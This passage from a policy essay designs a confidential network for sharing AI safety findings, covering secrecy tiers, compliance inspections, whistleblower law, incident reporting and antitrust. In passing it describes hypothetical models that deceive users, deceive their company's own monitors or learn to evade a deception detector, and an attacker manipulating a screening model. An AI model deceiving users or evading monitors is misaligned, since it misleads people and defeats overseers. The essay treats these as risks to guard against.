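Authors can deliberately understate or overstate the danger of a finding. The university group might leave out the 30% saving so that it can publish quickly. A company might exaggerate a danger so that its rivals can't read a useful method, or so that nobody can check a weak result.

The NeurIPS proposal guards against strategic omission by treating a paper as sensitive if it reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, whatever the authors conclude. A network could similarly require every submission to state how the method affects training cost, even if the answer is "not at all" or "not tested". A reviewer who doubted the answer could run a small experiment. This would catch an author who hid a known saving, but not one who hadn't noticed it.

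If authors ask for too much secrecy, the NeurIPS panel can move the evidence to a more open tier. Authors who refuse may keep the claim only in a weaker form, and their paper can be rejected if they asked for secrecy in bad faith. A senior committee chooses which organisation hosts the review, so authors can't look for a lenient one. The panel rechecks a sample of the hosts' decisions to keep them consistent.

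*Epistemic Norms* adds random checks, including a lottery that sends some important claims to an independent team for testing. If the network checked 20% of its restricted findings, a company that had wrongly restricted five would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked. But reviewers would still have to recognise the exaggeration, which is difficult if the company knows more about the method than they do.

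Companies may also use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. Suppose a member applies the map to its own released model, finds that the model deceives users in one conversation in 200, and asks to have the finding placed in the top tier because the map contains the training shortcut. The committee's form has a question about who could misuse the information, and bad publicity doesn't count as misuse. The committee could restrict the shortcut and still publish the rate of deception.

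That works only if the committee is independent. *Epistemic Norms* allows a company's own safety team to replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, though claims that a method reduces severe risks still need a named external reviewer. A network should probably not allow this exception, because a company could describe almost any embarrassing result as proprietary.

The designs differ on whether to name the people who decide. Under *Epistemic Norms*, they sign the public log by name so that critics know whom to hold responsible, while the NeurIPS panel signs only by role. In a network, a public list of names would also show thieves who has read the most sensitive findings, so it would be safer to give the names to an outside overseer. A log entry such as "interpretability, training cost" also shows rivals where to look, much as the missing physics papers did for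 Flerov. The network could instead publish broader categories every three months, though outsiders would then find it harder to challenge a particular decision.

### Who may join, and what rivals may do with a finding

Whoever funds the network will want a say in who joins. Companies would be more likely to participate if they chose the members, but they might keep out critics and small competitors. Letting existing members elect new ones protected JASON from its sponsors, but it can produce a group of people who think alike. The better choice may be an admissions panel that excludes company employees and whose members serve fixed terms, like the three-year terms for reviewers in the NeurIPS proposal.

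The same panel should decide on expulsions, because companies would gain from removing a rival. The custodian could immediately suspend a member's access while the panel heard the case. Expulsion would stop a company from receiving new findings, but its staff would still know the ones it had already received.

The network must also decide whether members may use the shortcut to train stronger models. Allowing this would attract companies but also spread the capability gain that the secrecy is meant to contain. Restricting members to safety work fits the network's purpose better but is harder to enforce. A company could keep employees who have read about the shortcut off its training teams for a year. porby warned that companies may regard people who have read restricted material as legally "tainted" and discourage their staff from joining.

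Scher suggests several ways to check compliance:

- An AI system could scan a company's code and report only whether it contained the forbidden method, without revealing other secrets.
- Inspectors could review the code for large training runs or work full-time inside the company.
- Five or more employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that nobody was using the method. This is cheap but wouldn't stop a determined cheat.
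- Whistleblowers could report violations through a protected channel.

Small experiments would be almost impossible to detect. Scher cites an analysis that found about half the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Training a leading model takes far more, so inspectors should concentrate on the largest runs.

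Even if inspectors find the shortcut there, the company can say that it made the discovery itself. Companies could deposit hashes of their own research notes with the custodian before reading anyone else's findings, so that a company that had already discovered the shortcut could prove it. The hashes wouldn't help a company whose researchers discovered the shortcut independently a month after a colleague in another department had read about it.

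Export law may also stop vetted foreign researchers from reading a finding in the United States without a licence. To avoid excluding them, the network could have custodians in several countries. The British group could deposit its work in Britain, and Americans could read it there, subject to British law. But the Americans might need a US licence to send back an improved version.

### What a contract can enforce

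A contract can require members to keep findings secret, use them only for agreed purposes and accept inspections. If a member breaks it, the others can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. Neither remedy helps much once a finding is public, because the damage from a leaked training method is hard to calculate and a court can't make competitors forget it. The contract also doesn't bind outsiders who make the discovery themselves, and members may have little legal recourse against an outsider who received a copy without knowing it was leaked.

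A contract also cannot override legal protections for whistleblowers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

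California's AI law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models may therefore not be covered, and a university researcher in the network would not be. Federal trade secret law also gives some protection to people who report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but a company can hide a danger without breaking the law. The network's contract should therefore let every reader take concerns about such dangers to an outside overseer who is allowed to see the findings.

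### Duties to tell the government

SB 53 can also require a company to report something it has promised to keep secret. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that large developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. The state may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests.

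Nobody has to report the group's map, because it isn't an incident. But if a company uses the map and discovers that its model has been deceiving the company's own monitors outside any test, that is a critical safety incident under SB 53 if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The company must then report it within 15 days of the discovery, whatever embargo the network has set. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May 2026 against information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. The network's contract should let the company report what its model did without describing how the map works, unless the law requires more.

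SB 53 covers fewer events than many people would expect. It did not apply to the OpenAI hack, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing, which are not yet law. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so one discovery could require reports to several states.

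State-approved auditors in California may eventually be able to check the network's decisions about what to keep secret. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law, SB 813, that creates these auditors. The criteria for approving them are due in May 2027, and companies don't have to hire them. The network could ask one to examine a sample of its restricted findings.

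The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but a private embargo doesn't excuse a company from reporting.

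### When cooperation looks like collusion

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that under US competition law, courts automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, but judge most by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Sharing the map to catch deceptive answers should be fairly easy to defend under that test.

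An agreement not to use the shortcut is riskier. If the university lends its method to companies for safety work only, the companies lose nothing they had before. But if they promise each other not to train models more cheaply, even with methods they discover themselves, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to limit output and hold back innovation. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. The network should therefore attach the restriction to each shared document and leave members free to use their own discoveries. This is easier to defend, though a dishonest company could claim that it found the shortcut itself.

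Existing laws offer partial protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of joint research, and companies that register it face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. But registration makes the participants public, and the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of cyber threat information, which could cover some jailbreaks but probably not a training method. That law was temporary and lapsed for several weeks in 2025, so a network would need to check that it was still in force. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

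Companies may still hesitate to cooperate. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. It then asked for comments on the subject by April 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still presented a debate over whether AI companies needed clearer guidance. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only publicly available ones, possibly because they feared scrutiny.

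AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That dispute is more about the pace of development than about sharing research, but a network that shared safety findings and also limited their use could be drawn into it.

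### When a member's assistant is an AI

Many members will want an AI model to explain the map, check its code or suggest experiments. If they paste the code into an ordinary chatbot, they send it to the company that runs the chatbot, which may be a rival of the company that made the finding. The chatbot company's automated filters may flag the conversation for an employee to read, and the company may later use the conversation as training data.

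A model doesn't normally retain a document after a conversation ends, unless the system saves notes for later sessions or the developer trains on the conversation. Training is the greater danger, because the finding could then reach every user of the next model. That model might also learn to evade the map. porby thought it worth keeping such material out of easily collected training data, but didn't want to make the system much harder to use for that reason alone.

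The rules for letting AI models read restricted findings could depend on the tier. A complete ban would be simplest, but it would slow members down while outsiders used AI to catch up. For the lowest tier, a contract that forbids the AI provider from training on members' conversations may be enough. For higher tiers, the custodian could run a model on its own offline computers, with no memory kept between sessions. The best models may not be available on those terms, because their developers rarely let anyone else hold the weights.

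*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar controls for AI systems that do sensitive research. People and other AI agents would reach these systems only through monitored cloud services, with identity checks, detailed records and immediate loss of access for misuse. These controls make misuse easier to trace, but the records can contain the finding itself, so storing them at another company gives thieves another target.

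The network could therefore keep two kinds of record, neither visible to the company that made the model. The first would be a log that shows an overseer who used the model, when, and for which finding. The second would be the conversations. The custodian would keep these encrypted, open them only to investigate a suspected leak, and delete them when the embargo ended.

AI could also help screen new submissions. A model with access to every restricted finding might flag a harmless-looking paper that supplies the missing step in another, as McMillan and Abelson's paper did in 1940. But an attacker who manipulated that model could learn about everything the network holds. It would be safer if the model could send only brief warnings to a human reviewer and authors could not query it directly.
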